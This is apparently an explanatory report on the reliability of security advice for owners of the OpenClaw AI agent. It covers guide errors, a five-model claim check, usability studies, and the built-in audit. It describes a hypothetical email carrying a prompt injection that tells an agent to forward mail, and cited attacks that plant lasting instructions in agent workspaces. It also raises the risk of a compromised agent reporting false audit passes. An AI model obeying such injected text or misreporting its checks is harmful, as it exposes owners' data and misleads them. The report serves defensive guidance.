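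Security Careers Help's *The Claw Wars* describes OpenClaw as a Python project with 6,500 or more GitHub stars. OpenClaw's documentation describes the code as TypeScript, and the project has hundreds of thousands of stars. Neither mistake would make an owner less safe, but both facts are easy to check, so the mistakes are a reason to check the article's security claims as well.

A false claim about protection is more serious. *Three-tier hardening, blue-team playbooks, scanners, and platform-specific deployment hardening*, an apparently automated digest, says OpenClaw 2026.2.25 has "hardware-backed vaults" and AI-driven detection of unusual behaviour. A hardware-backed vault would normally protect keys with a dedicated chip, which is hard to reconcile with the unencrypted Secret Store that OpenClaw 2.0 introduced six months later. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security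 dumpster fire* (2026) also describes the unencrypted store. An owner who believed the digest might leave keys in a plain file, thinking a vault protected them.

Automated sites can produce a fluent summary without the facts, as ClawBeat did with the article its software could not open. A careful reader can see ClawBeat's AI label and follow its link to the original, but readers lose both when somebody copies a claim from the summary into a tutorial.

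Reports of security flaws are another source of errors. By 30 April 2026, OpenClaw had received 1,309 security reports, published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 87% of the reports that their senders had labelled critical. The maintainers were judging complaints about their own software, so they may have rejected too many. But some reports were clearly wrong. centminmod describes one from an "automated bug hunting system" about a login flaw in a file that OpenClaw's code doesn't contain. Another automated report proposed a fix that would have broken the normal handling of file types.

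Large numbers are particularly easy to pass on. In January 2026 an automated platform called Argus reported 512 security findings in OpenClaw, eight of them critical. centminmod traced 255 of the 512 findings, about half, to a tool that looks for text resembling secret keys. Most of these matches were text such as test data and random identifiers. Someone who repeats "512 findings" quotes the scan accurately, but readers will probably take it to mean 512 ways to break in.

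### Five models compared with the source code

centminmod's guide began as a comparison of explanations of OpenClaw by five AI models. Its rule for settling disagreements was "Repo docs + code win", meaning that OpenClaw's documentation and source code took priority over anything a model had written. Two of the texts that the models analysed were alarming security reviews, each with eight supposedly critical flaws. The first was the Argus scan. The second was an article on Medium in which Saad Khalid described what he called a complete penetration test.

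According to the comparison, none of the 16 claims was an exploitable vulnerability as described. The table shows how the models did by that standard.

| Model | Argus scan | Medium article |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Rejected all eight claims | Rejected all eight claims |
| Copilot GPT-5.2 | Rejected all eight | Rejected all eight, with a minor error on one |
| GLM 4.7 | Rejected all eight | Analysed claims that the article didn't make |
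| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Accepted one | Accepted three |
| Kimi K2.5 | Accepted all eight | Accepted all eight |

The two best models checked the claims against the code, but centminmod found no sign that Gemini or Kimi did. Kimi also repeated Khalid's verdict, "Do Not Deploy", and recommended fixes for flaws that didn't exist. centminmod praises Kimi's analogies for beginners, but a model that explains a report clearly without checking it can make a false claim more convincing.

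GLM had also checked code, but on the Medium article it assessed the wrong claims. One concerned a vulnerability with an identifier from 2024, before OpenClaw existed. Readers who knew the launch date could have caught this mistake, but those who had seen the draft that misdated the launch to 2024 might not have.

The comparison has weaknesses of its own. centminmod doesn't name who graded the models, and the fuller analysis that the guide cites is by Opus 4.5, which ranked first. If Opus also did the grading, it graded its own work. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, provides some outside support on the Argus scan. He called some of its claims accurate but "by design" and others incorrect or overstated. But he is hardly neutral, and his comment names only five of the eight claims. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their ranking is of little use to someone choosing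 a chatbot now, though the comparison still shows the value of checking claims against the code.

Calling something "not a vulnerability" can also mislead owners. The Argus scan flagged OpenClaw for keeping login tokens in plain text. centminmod classifies this as true but intentional, since many command-line tools do the same. Even if it isn't a programming mistake, the owner is still at risk because a malicious skill can read the file. Kimi's suggestion to use the operating system's password store was a reasonable precaution, although the reason it gave was wrong.

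centminmod's rebuttal of the Medium article has a similar gap. centminmod argues that Khalid's attacks would have to get past several layers of defence, including the Docker sandbox, but notes elsewhere in the same guide that the sandbox is off by default. Some of Khalid's claims were also close to real problems. He warned that an attacker could misuse environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to the commands it runs, and OpenClaw later started blocking dangerous ones. He was also concerned about a set-up command for the sandbox, and OpenClaw fixed a high-severity flaw in how it ran that command, though not the one he described.

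Checking the source code didn't prevent simple mistakes either. centminmod writes that OpenClaw had fixed all of its officially disclosed vulnerabilities in version 2026.1.29, just above a table that lists one as fixed in 2026.1.30. That flaw could let a crafted message expose private files on the owner's machine. An owner who read only the sentence would have stopped updating one release too early.

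### Does popularity show that advice is correct?

People often choose between guides by their stars, votes or views. The best evidence on whether this works is about programming advice. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the answers. They collected 953 groups of similar security-related code examples, and judged 785 of the answers secure and 644 insecure.

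| Average | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 18,713 | 36,508 |
| Score from votes | 5 | 14 |
| Duplicates | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The insecure answers in this sample were more popular than the secure ones, with nearly twice as many views and almost three times the score. They also had more duplicates, so a programmer looking for a second opinion could easily have found the same insecure code again.

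These figures don't show that voters prefer insecure code. A few very popular answers can raise an average, and Stack Overflow counts views per question, so good and bad answers to the same question have the same view count. Age may also matter, because older answers have had longer to collect votes. Some will have been acceptable when posted, and the votes they received then still count now that the advice is outdated.

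An author's reputation was a somewhat better guide. About a third (34%) of the answers by the site's most trusted users were still insecure, compared with 45% of the whole sample.

Programmers can see whether code runs much more easily than whether it is secure, so an answer may win votes just for making an error message disappear. Agent owners face a similar problem. For connection errors behind a proxy, Bhardwaj recommends settings that relax OpenClaw's checks, and a reader who used them would notice only that the agent was working again. Votes on Reddit and stars on GitHub probably have the same weakness, but the Stack Overflow study tested neither, and it examined code rather than settings.

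### How certain the guides sound

Advice can be correct and still promise too much. The table covers passages from six texts of different kinds. Four are discussed above, and the other two are CertiK's *OpenClaw security report*, from a company that sells security services, and OpenClaw's *Formal verification*, an official documentation page about mathematical models of parts of the software. This small selection illustrates careful and careless wording but can't measure how common either is.

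| Text | Date or version | Condition or limit stated | Way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Toronto | Affects versions before 2026.1.29 | Keeping the gateway on loopback doesn't stop the attack | Compare the installed version |
| BeyondMachines | 2026.2.14 or later | Owners who can't update should avoid untrusted networks and turn off unused extensions | Compare the installed version |
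| SOUL.md | 12 March 2026, version 2026.3.11 | The flaw affects gateways in trusted-proxy mode | Compare the installed version and the proxy setting |
| CertiK | "More mature, hardened versions" | Non-technical users should wait for these | No test of when a version is mature enough |
| centminmod | Open issues last checked on 7 February 2026 | A clean scan of a skill is no guarantee | Run OpenClaw's audit command and look up the server's address on Shodan |
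| OpenClaw | The models may differ from the current code | The models don't prove that OpenClaw is secure | Run the models again, if the reader can find them |

The University of Toronto's notice is the most useful of these on the limits of precautions, because the university names one that readers may already have taken and warns that it won't work against this flaw. SecurityWeek quotes the maker of a protective tool who is similarly frank: "We don't claim to 'solve' prompt injection."

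Tone was a poor indicator of precision. BeyondMachines tells readers in capital letters to avoid AI applications like the plague, but then gives an exact version to install and a fallback for people who can't install it. CertiK's advice to wait for a mature enough version is calmer and probably sensible for beginners, particularly since the company could have recommended its own services instead. But CertiK doesn't say how a beginner would recognise such a version, so it is unclear when the advice stops applying, and nobody can show that it was wrong.

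Headlines are often worded with more certainty than the articles below them. SOUL.md's headline gives 40,000 instances as "still exposed", but it omits that the flaw the article opens with affects only gateways behind a reverse proxy in one mode.

Guides with "every" or "complete" in their titles can quickly become outdated when software changes this fast. MintMCP, which writes for companies that use agents, published "Every OpenClaw CVE Explained" on 4 March 2026 and a "Complete Breakdown" of 92 security advisories eight days later. Fort had counted 73 in mid-February. By 30 April OpenClaw had published 535, so the breakdown covered about 17% of them. (Pirch and colleagues and IMDA give lower totals for April, but even the lowest is above 92.) Both titles may have been accurate when published, but a dated title, such as "all advisories to 12 March", would have stayed accurate.

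centminmod's most confident line is "If you only do one security thing, do this", followed by the command that runs OpenClaw's security audit and corrects some settings. By centminmod's own count, the audit catches about six of 37 documented problems, and most of the rest need changes to OpenClaw's code. For an owner who really will do only one thing, installing updates looks like the better choice. The guide deserves credit for publishing the count, but it appears much further down, where the person who wants to do only one thing is least likely to read it.

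OpenClaw's page on formal verification states its limits clearly, including that some results assume the owner has configured the software correctly. It also gives instructions for reproducing the results, which few guides do. But the instructions depend on a separate repository that, according to the page, can no longer be found on GitHub.

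## Whether owners can carry out the advice and check the result

Correct advice protects only the owners who manage to follow it. In the actionability ratings described earlier, people guessed how hard a task would be, and nobody watched them try it. To see what happens in practice, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026), in *Am I Just Dumb?*, gave 28 people in the Netherlands smart-home devices and two pieces of government security advice.

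### Two simple instructions

The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, combined advice from several countries' official campaigns and printed it on two cards. On one, they told readers to change the default password, which they described as a simple, publicly known password that comes with the device. On the other, they told readers to check for updates and listed three steps.

The devices were six Amazon bestsellers: a smart plug, a humidity sensor, a doorbell chime, an Echo Dot speaker, a printer and an indoor camera. Each person tried both instructions on three of them, with about ten minutes per attempt, for a total of 168 sessions. Participants could use manuals and search the web, and they only had to show how they would make a change, not complete it. The researchers warned them at the start that some settings might not exist.

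| What the person reached | Sessions | Sessions in which they believed they had followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No password setting | 33 | 1 |
| The password of an online account | 50 | 49 |
| A password on the device itself | 1 | 1 |
| No update | 27 | 0 |
| An update for the phone app only | 19 | 19 |
| The update status of the device itself | 38 | 35 |

Most people who found a password setting found the one for their online account with the manufacturer. Changing that password may be worthwhile, but it doesn't change a publicly known password on the device. Only one person reached a password on a device, which was a printer. That password was unique to the printer, so it wasn't the kind the card described either.

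The researchers had searched the devices, apps, manuals and websites beforehand and found no shared default password on any of the six devices. The password task was therefore probably impossible, but no participant concluded this. People who found nothing searched for almost ten minutes on average, compared with just over three for those who stopped once they found an account password. Support pages and web searches gave them little help. Half led to no relevant setting, and none stated that a device had no default password.

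Half of the participants blamed themselves, including the one who asked the question in the paper's title. Those who blamed themselves did about as well as the others.

The update card worked best on the camera, where people found the update status in 11 of 13 sessions. The camera's app used the card's word "Update" and showed a message that the devices were up to date. Other apps used the word "firmware" (the software built into a device), which wasn't on the card. One participant avoided firmware for fear of breaking something. On the smart plug, the menu entries for the device and the app were next to each other, and people chose the wrong one in 7 of 16 sessions.

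People were right whenever they thought they had failed, but in 70 of the 105 sessions in which they thought they had succeeded, they had not achieved what the card described.

This was a small laboratory study of mostly well-educated people, and only one device had an interface in Dutch. The researchers deliberately chose the devices without first checking that they had default passwords, because campaigns send the same advice to everybody. The password results therefore reflect the advice more than people's skill.

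### What this suggests about agents

The study didn't include self-hosted agents, so applying it to them is an inference. OpenClaw has several parts that an owner could confuse in the same way. Someone who reads "change your password" might change their model provider password and leave a weak gateway password in place. Someone who reads "update OpenClaw" might update the Android app and assume that this also fixed the gateway. Both would see a message confirming that the change had worked.

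Advice to choose a setting that is already the default could cause as much trouble as a missing default password. An owner told to switch the gateway to loopback may not find the setting in the configuration file, because the default applies even if the file doesn't mention it. The owner might then waste time searching or add an incorrect value.

Agent owners may do better than the Delft participants because many are comfortable with a command line and OpenClaw has commands that report which settings are in force. Those participants had no way to confirm that a setting didn't exist. Their error rates therefore can't be applied to agent owners, but owners could plausibly make the same kind of mistake.

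How hard advice seems also depends on who is reading it. Van Harten and colleagues cite a survey by Lawo, Hindrichs and Stevens (2026), *Who Can Actually Follow IT-Security Advice?*, in which 348 people rated the usability of 29 pieces of advice. Differences in the ratings were more closely linked to readers' characteristics than to measurable features of the text, so simpler wording may help less than advice writers hope. But these ratings were also opinions, and some readers may have been less confident. The Delft participants who blamed themselves were no less successful, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean that the reader would fail.

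### Choosing the risk at setup

Reddit posts and comments also show how OpenClaw owners think about risk. Ma and colleagues used a language model to classify 73,093 of them, written between 31 January and 26 April 2026. For each one, the model labelled the value at stake, such as security or affordability, whether the writer's experience had met that value, and any consequence the writer described.

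The value was met in only 10.7% of the 1,026 posts about exposure to risk, compared with 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did a task. The rate is low partly because a post counted as risk exposure only if it reported or clearly anticipated harm, so owners who were happy with their security would rarely appear in this group. The figure also counts posts rather than owners, and one owner could have written many of them, so it doesn't mean that nine out of ten owners are insecure.

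The researchers also found that owners mostly described risk as access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. When they installed the agent, they had decided which files, accounts and networks it could reach. One owner was afraid to connect the agent to their company's data, and another put it on a rented server to keep it away from their files. This finding comes from one researcher's reading of only 20 excerpts for each combination of topic and consequence, so it shows how some owners think but not how common that thinking is.

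If the pattern is common, owners make some of their most important security decisions when they know the software least. An owner who finds a guide a month later needs a reason to reconsider a set-up that appears to work. Some owners in the same study also kept extending what their agents could do, including one who planned to add a phone number and a debit card. A security check on installation day would miss these later additions.

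One post that Ma and colleagues quote repeats the common mistake about OpenClaw's default network address, and they accept it as an example of software that "shipped open". The sandbox would have been a better example.

Other posts show owners struggling to use the protections they had. One owner's Mac mini kept asking for permission to do things they had requested, and they wrote, "I feel like I haven't set things up correctly." Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval requests never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to approve each step.

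### OpenClaw's security audit

Owners can check many settings at once by running the command "openclaw security audit". According to a community guide, the *security audit command reference*, it looks for common mistakes in the configuration, file permissions and chat channel rules. The basic command changes nothing and doesn't try to connect to the gateway. With the option "--deep", it also scans the code of installed plugins and skills.

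Some of its warnings could catch the sort of false confidence seen in Delft. For example, it warns owners who have filled in the settings for a Docker sandbox but left the sandbox off, or who have written a command-blocking rule in a form that has no effect. An older copy of OpenClaw's manual lists two more warnings, one for when several people's direct messages go into the same conversation and one for when a relatively small model has web access and no sandbox.

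The "--fix" option makes some corrections automatically, which the same manual summarises as "chmod, tighten defaults". Chmod is a command that changes who can read or alter a file, so this part of the fix can stop other accounts on the computer from reading OpenClaw's files. The second part makes some loose settings stricter. Neither part replaces a token that somebody has already copied or reverses what a malicious skill has done, so an owner who uses "--fix" should run the audit again to see which problems remain.

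The audit doesn't search OpenClaw's source code for vulnerabilities, so it would not have found the flaws Trail of Bits confirmed. The basic command also can't show whether strangers can reach the gateway through a port Docker has opened, because checking this requires a scan from another network.

The audit may not check everything within its scope. According to OpenClaw's documentation, if the command can't retrieve a stored secret, it reports the problem and continues. If a file changes while the audit is reading it, the audit reports a scan failure, and the owner should run it again. A report with no security warnings is therefore less reassuring if it contains messages like these.

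The audit also lists settings whose names begin with "dangerous" or "dangerously". The maintainers treat turning one on as the owner's deliberate choice and don't count it as a vulnerability in OpenClaw. An owner who copied such a setting from a tutorial to get rid of an error may not have realised they were making that choice.

### A clean audit and a hostile email

Suppose a man uses OpenClaw to summarise his email each morning. He has followed the usual advice carefully, and the audit gives no warnings. The agent's mail program runs in the sandbox, with network access and a login that can read and send mail. He approved the program permanently because he was tired of confirming every search.

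One morning, a message that looks like a delivery notice contains an instruction to forward his recent mail to a stranger.

| Setting | His choice | Effect on this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway address | Loopback | None, because the message arrives through his email account |
| Direct messages | Pairing | None, because he asked for the summary himself |
| File permissions | Only his account can read OpenClaw's files | None, because the agent already has the mail login |
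| Sandbox | On for every session | It protects files outside the sandbox, but the mail program works inside it |
| Model | A leading commercial model | It will probably ignore the instruction, but might not |

His settings are sensible, and each reduces some other risk, but he depends almost entirely on the model to ignore the instruction in this email. If the model follows it, the agent can send the mail without asking him. He could then rerun the audit and get the same clean result, because the attack didn't change any settings.

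A login that can't send mail would stop this attack. Requiring the owner to approve each outgoing message would also help if he read the requests. The owner still has to decide whether the agent needs to send mail, because the audit can't determine that. "Run the audit" is therefore correct advice for finding risky settings, if the owner acts on the results, but it wouldn't stop the hostile message in this example.

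### Aegis4All, a skill for non-technical owners

Some owners would find even the audit difficult to use. For them, *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* introduces Aegis4All, a skill that makes the agent check and help secure its own set-up. It consists of written instructions, which the agent follows when the owner types one of three phrases:

- "Safe check" runs the official audit, adds checks on subjects such as billing and backups, and gives a score out of 100.
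- "Inject rules" adds 146 lines of safety rules to the agent's instruction files, if the owner agrees.
- "Show guide" lists six guides to tasks such as moving keys out of the main settings file and limiting who can message the agent.

The developers tested the skill on one Linux computer and one Windows computer. After some repairs, the score rose from 58 to 76 on Linux and from 62.5 to 76.5 on Windows. Aegis4All produced these scores itself, so the increases show that the set-ups came closer to its recommendations. The tests did not include any attacks, so they do not show whether the set-ups became harder to attack.

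An agent can apparently also score 76 overall while serious problems remain. On Linux, the first scan failed the agent for having the sandbox off and lacking an adequate login token. The list of repairs covers direct messages, group chats and logs, but not the sandbox or the token.

The paper's claim that there were no false alarms is doubtful. Both computers failed a check because their settings didn't specify who could send the agent direct messages. OpenClaw then defaults to pairing, one of the two options Aegis4All recommends.

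Ten volunteers with no background in computing took part in a separate study, and only one had tried an autonomous agent before. All ten ran the scan. Six completed all the repairs, and four completed some. The group's average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30.

The guides were harder to use than the scan. Six of the seven people who reported a basic understanding of the guides completed the repairs, but none of the three who found them confusing did. Participants' average confidence in configuring an agent rose only from 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5. Their self-rated awareness of the risks fell slightly because some realised they had known less than they thought.

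The counts of completed repairs may be too high, because they appear to come from a questionnaire that participants filled in afterwards, and the Delft study shows how often people wrongly believe they have finished a security task. The scores provide a partial check, but they again measure compliance with Aegis4All's own advice. The Aegis4All study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have done as well with the official audit or a written guide.

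### Asking an agent to secure itself

A skill like Aegis4All is convenient because the agent does much of the work, but the agent may already be compromised. If someone has planted a hostile instruction in its files, the agent may read it along with the owner's request for a check. It could then skip a test or report a false pass. The paper on Aegis4All cites experiments by Tan and colleagues (2026), who planted lasting instructions in agents' workspaces. Their attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, even on models that were good at resisting a single hostile message.

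Aegis4All's safety rules are open to the same tampering, because it stores them in ordinary instruction files such as AGENTS.md.

Letting the agent repair its own settings is also risky, because an agent that can tighten them can usually loosen them too. A hostile email might then cause it to undo the repair. Aegis4All's own checklist warns about agents with access to tools that control the gateway. An owner who grants this access for a repair should remove it afterwards.

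The agent also can't safely make some repairs. In both tests, Aegis4All advised running OpenClaw under a standard user account, but the agent refused to make the change because it would have shut down the gateway. The refusal was reasonable, but it left one of the most important repairs to the owner, who might be the person least able to make it. On the Windows computer, OpenClaw was running as an administrator, so an intruder who took control of it could have taken over the whole machine.

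The official audit is more predictable than Aegis4All because it is an ordinary program with fixed checks, while Aegis4All relies on a language model to carry out its additional checks and report the results. An owner can avoid relying on the model by running the audit command in a terminal and reading the output there. The agent can still explain a warning or suggest which setting to change, and the owner can run the command again to see whether the warning has gone. After a suspected break-in, this isn't enough, because an intruder who controlled the computer could have altered the audit program too.

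## What makes the guidance better

Some of the faults in security advice come from how people write it. For *Who Comes Up with this Stuff?*, Neil, Ramulu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who had written security advice for non-specialists. Twelve were freelancers, six worked for universities and three worked in industry. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before OpenClaw existed, so they are only indirect evidence of why guides to agents have similar faults.

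### How authors choose what to write

Twenty of the 21 authors drew on outside sources such as privacy laws and technical standards. Thirteen chose topics in response to recent incidents or trends, and 16 updated their advice when a new threat became prominent.

Advice writers seldom removed anything. When Neil and colleagues asked them which topics they gave low priority, most had little to say, and only four mentioned dropping or playing down advice on obsolete technology. The researchers concluded that legal pressure to cover everything and limit liability didn't explain the volume of advice, because only seven writers said that lawyers were routinely involved.

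Nearly all the authors tried to make their advice usable, but they had no common method. Eight simplified the language, and six considered how they would follow the advice themselves, which is a weak test if the reader is a beginner. The authors rarely mentioned talking to readers. Twenty said their organisation had a help desk or similar team to answer questions, and one expected confused readers to contact it. For OpenClaw owners, the nearest equivalent to a help desk is usually a forum.

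Seventeen of the authors also had a senior colleague review their work, which Reddit commenters don't have. Some guides may not have a human author. OpenClaw Playbook, which costs $19.99, is advertised as "Written by an AI with a real job."

Five changes could improve advice for agent owners, although nobody has tested any of them on guides to OpenClaw.

### A short, ranked list

Writers who rank their advice have to decide what matters most, which the experts in Redmiles and colleagues' study struggled to do. Claw Planet, a community site, limits its OpenClaw checklist to 12 checks. It says the defaults suit a laptop whose owner is the only person messaging the agent, and that the owner should review them again after connecting a public chat channel or moving the gateway to a rented server.

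The drawback is that writers have to leave out good advice, and readers may blame them if an omitted precaution would have prevented a break-in. A single ranking also can't suit everyone. The network address is urgent for someone using a container on a rented server, but a regular laptop installation already has the safer setting.

Separate lists for different set-ups would help. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* does this for remote access. It covers five arrangements, from an SSH tunnel for personal use to a public gateway, and lists the protections each requires. Thomas and colleagues' objection to short lists still applies, because a list can't diagnose one person's problem.

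### A version and a review date

A date is useful only if readers know what the author checked. Remote OpenClaw's *OpenClaw Docker Security and Production Deployment Guide (2026)* (2026) says that the post "was reviewed and updated" but names no OpenClaw version or test, so readers can't tell whether the author tried every command or corrected one sentence. Claw Planet is more candid, saying that nobody has yet tried its checks on a real installation and that it will mark them as tested when somebody does.

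A flaw described by OSV shows why the version matters. Before OpenClaw 2026.4.23, a model under an attacker's influence could save unsafe settings if it had access to the tool that controls the gateway. The developers had kept a list of settings the model must not change, but the list became incomplete as the software grew, so they replaced it with a list of settings the model may change. Advice to tighten the settings therefore had to include a minimum version. It also had to include an instruction to check the settings again after updating, because unsafe changes could survive a restart.

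Reviewing every item takes time, and authors already neglect it. One university writer told Neil and colleagues that "we're not really that good at" checking old pages. Frequent review dates could also make readers distrust advice that rarely goes out of date, such as giving the agent its own email account. Authors could review commands and settings with each major release and general principles once or twice a year.

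### A named threat and its conditions

Some advice is true only if the reader also does something else. An owner who wants an agent to read files but not change them might block its "write" tool. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, this doesn't work if the agent can still run commands, because commands can also change files.

The runbook's own "minimum safe baseline" is a similar case. It uses the "non-main" sandbox mode, which leaves the owner's main chat outside the sandbox, but it also blocks all commands. Someone who copies only the sandbox setting gets much less protection than the maintainers intended.

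A warning is hard to use if it doesn't say what an attacker could do. The sample code in E2B's *OpenClaw gateway* turns on two settings that a comment in the code calls "insecure", but the comment doesn't say how an attacker could use them. According to OpenClaw, one of the two no longer has any effect. By contrast, *Secure Deployment in Docker* begins by naming the set-up it covers, which is Docker in a virtual machine run by the Proxmox software. Its author promises the results only if readers apply and verify every layer.

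Conditions make advice longer, and many people already struggle to understand security documents. Readers may also skip the conditions. Putting the condition first, as in "If you installed OpenClaw in a container", at least lets readers with other setups move on quickly.

### A test the reader can run

Some of the Delft participants who wrongly thought they had followed the advice could have discovered their mistake with a test. Claw Planet provides one, a command that lists the gateway's address, and shows the expected result, 127.0.0.1:18789. The command is for Linux, so a Mac owner would need a different one.

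OpenClaw's maintainers recommend testing a change by confirming that an authorised connection works and an unauthorised one fails. If a stranger's message gets no answer, pairing may have blocked it, or the whole agent may be down. If the agent answers the owner's message, the owner knows it isn't down.

Tests take time and can do damage, so an owner checking whether the agent asks before deleting files should use worthless ones. Passing a test can also create false confidence, because a model that ignores one hostile email may obey the next, whereas a closed port normally stays closed until somebody changes something. The guide should therefore explain what a pass means.

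### Trials with owners

Two of the researchers behind the author interviews, Harshini Sri Ramulu and Yasemin Acar, also helped test a shorter set of advice on the public. For *It's Time. Time for Digital Security*, Rotthaler, Ramulu and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 brief pieces of general security advice and built an Android app to deliver them. The 30-day study had 74 participants. According to Paderborn University, where it was developed, the app gives users short daily tasks on subjects such as two-factor authentication.

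Rotthaler and colleagues measured whether people found the app's advice understandable, practical and useful, whether they adopted it, and whether their awareness and behaviour changed. They report that participants rated most of the tasks well on all three qualities and that the app led to secure behaviour. According to the university, app users improved significantly more than a control group, so taking part in a study is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

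This is encouraging evidence for small, practical tasks. But the app combined several changes, including short texts and daily delivery, so the overall result doesn't show which ones helped. The study also didn't measure whether participants suffered fewer attacks. Securing a phone or an online account is also different from configuring an agent.

Researchers could run a trial for OpenClaw by giving one group an ordinary guide and another group a revised one, with both groups using the same version of the software. They could then inspect each installation instead of asking people whether they had succeeded, checking, for example, whether the sandbox is on and whether the agent's login can delete email.

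Such a trial costs money, and OpenClaw may change before the results appear. With a few dozen owners, it would also be too small to show a difference in actual break-ins. It would be cheaper to start by watching a handful of people try a draft, and the Delft study shows that even a small test can expose bad advice.

### Should the software do the work?

A safe default removes a task that better instructions would still leave to the owner. *Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection* provides some evidence that this matters. In its survey of 902 people about 30 protective practices, fully automatic practices were more widespread than those that needed repeated attention. Manual practices were also more widespread than those needing repeated attention, so the result supports avoiding repeated chores more than it supports automation itself.

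OpenClaw's maintainers call its default settings "conservative", while IMDA called them "permissive" in May 2026. The maintainers are mainly describing who can reach the agent, and the defaults for access are fairly strict on a regular installation. IMDA was also concerned with what the agent can do once somebody reaches it, and the sandbox is still off by default.

Turning the sandbox on for everyone would protect owners who never read a guide. It would also break skills that need the internet, and some owners would respond by turning it off for good. Other products provide more protection. Docker (2026) describes a service that runs an agent in a small virtual machine and adds the keys for model providers outside it, so the agent never has them.

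The owner has to decide whether an agent should read their medical email. IMDA argues that owners should accept the risks of broader access intentionally, not because they overlooked a default. The software could help by prompting owners to choose when they connect an account, and by offering read-only access first where the email provider supports it. Guides would then need less advice on settings and more on which accounts to connect.

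### Who should maintain the advice?

OpenClaw's developers should maintain the facts about each version, because they know when a setting changes and can update the manual in the same release. They are less suited to judging their own product. The manual was also wrong about the container default for a time.

Volunteers can test the developers' claims and explain them to beginners. They are independent and often quick, but they may lose interest, so a shared collection of advice would be safer than one person's website. Two of the advice writers Neil and colleagues interviewed proposed something similar, an open repository where writers could discuss current problems and solutions.

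Hosting companies should maintain instructions for their own installations. Unlike tutorial writers, they can also correct the template so that customers don't have to. But their wish to make setup easy can lead them to weaken security, as E2B's "insecure" settings show.

Governments are too slow to track every release of OpenClaw, but they could pay for independent tests and trials. Haimerl (2025), describing a white paper by Bavarian researchers, notes that companies have digital security departments, while private households often lack knowledge and support. Public money is easiest to justify for work that benefits many owners but that companies have little reason to fund.

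### Rewriting one piece of advice

"Put it in Docker and you are safe" is memorable, but it doesn't identify the danger or the product. "Docker" could mean a container for the whole gateway, OpenClaw's sandbox for tools, or Docker's newer virtual machines. The version below is about the sandbox and follows OpenClaw's documentation, but nobody has tested it on a fresh installation.

| Part | Improved advice |
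|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop the agent's commands from reading or changing most of the files on your computer. |
| Applies to | OpenClaw 2026.9.3, installed directly on your computer, with Docker already working. |
| Action | Set `agents.defaults.sandbox.mode` to `"all"` and `tools.elevated.enabled` to `false`. Share only the folders the agent needs, and never share the Docker socket. |
| Check | Run `openclaw sandbox explain`. It should show the mode as "all" and your session as sandboxed. Then ask the agent to create a file in its own folder, which should work, and to open a harmless test file on your desktop, which should fail. |
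| Remaining risk | The agent can still misuse any account, message or folder you give it. A flaw in OpenClaw or Docker could also let it out of the sandbox. |
| Review | Checked against the documentation on 5 December 2026. Check again after any release that changes the sandbox, and by 5 March 2027 at the latest. |

Stating the purpose replaces "safe" with a testable claim. Owners worried about their email can also see that they need different advice.

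The version and type of installation matter because the same steps can be risky on a different setup, particularly if the gateway itself runs in a container and needs the Docker socket.

The action gives exact settings so that readers don't have to guess what "put it in Docker" means. It turns off elevated commands because they are designed to bypass the sandbox. It includes advice on folders because the sandbox can read and, by default, change any files the owner shares with it.

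The check has two parts because a refusal might come from the model rather than the sandbox, and the command's report might not alert the owner to a folder shared by mistake.

Stating the remaining risk avoids the original's overconfidence. The review line shows what the author checked, which a date alone would not. The new version is many times longer, so someone posting it as a forum comment might include only the purpose and action and link to the rest.

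### A first hour with a new agent

The order below is a judgement based on the evidence so far, and nobody has tested it. It is for someone who is installing OpenClaw on a home computer in late 2026 and will be its only user.

1. **Choose one job and create a separate account for it.** Give that account as little access as the job allows, and don't connect it yet.
2. **Install the latest stable release from OpenClaw's own website.** Choose a current model that has done well in prompt-injection tests, and set a spending limit with its provider.
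3. **Leave the network, login and pairing defaults alone.** Run `openclaw security audit` in a terminal, then check that a phone on the same Wi-Fi can't open the control page.
4. **Turn on the sandbox** and check it, as in the rewritten advice.
5. **Make the agent ask before running commands.** Refuse a harmless request to see that it really stops, and practise shutting down the gateway from the computer itself.
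6. **Make a backup** of OpenClaw's settings and of any data that the agent will be able to change.
7. **Connect the new account** with a few unimportant messages or files. Add no skills except one that the job requires, and read that one first.

Choosing the account comes first because no later step fully makes up for a bad choice. Connecting the agent comes last so that if the owner runs out of time, the agent can reach very little.

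The order follows the conclusion of Akhond and colleagues that owners need several layers of defence instead of a single fix. It isn't based on the number of Reddit suggestions for each strategy, because popularity doesn't show what works. The order of the middle steps is open to argument. Someone whose agent will only handle email might reasonably set up approval before the sandbox, because sending the wrong message is a bigger danger to them than losing a file.

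The last step can also weaken the fourth, because a mail skill needs internet access inside the sandbox. With that access, the agent could send data out by other routes even if its login can't send mail.

Owners can set up remote access later. The runbook advises changing one thing at a time, and OpenClaw warns owners not to expose the gateway until they can explain who can reach it, how those people log in, and which agents and tools they can use. An owner whose agent is already exposed should start with the runbook's rollback plan, which returns the gateway to loopback, turns off direct messages, blocks commands and replaces the keys.
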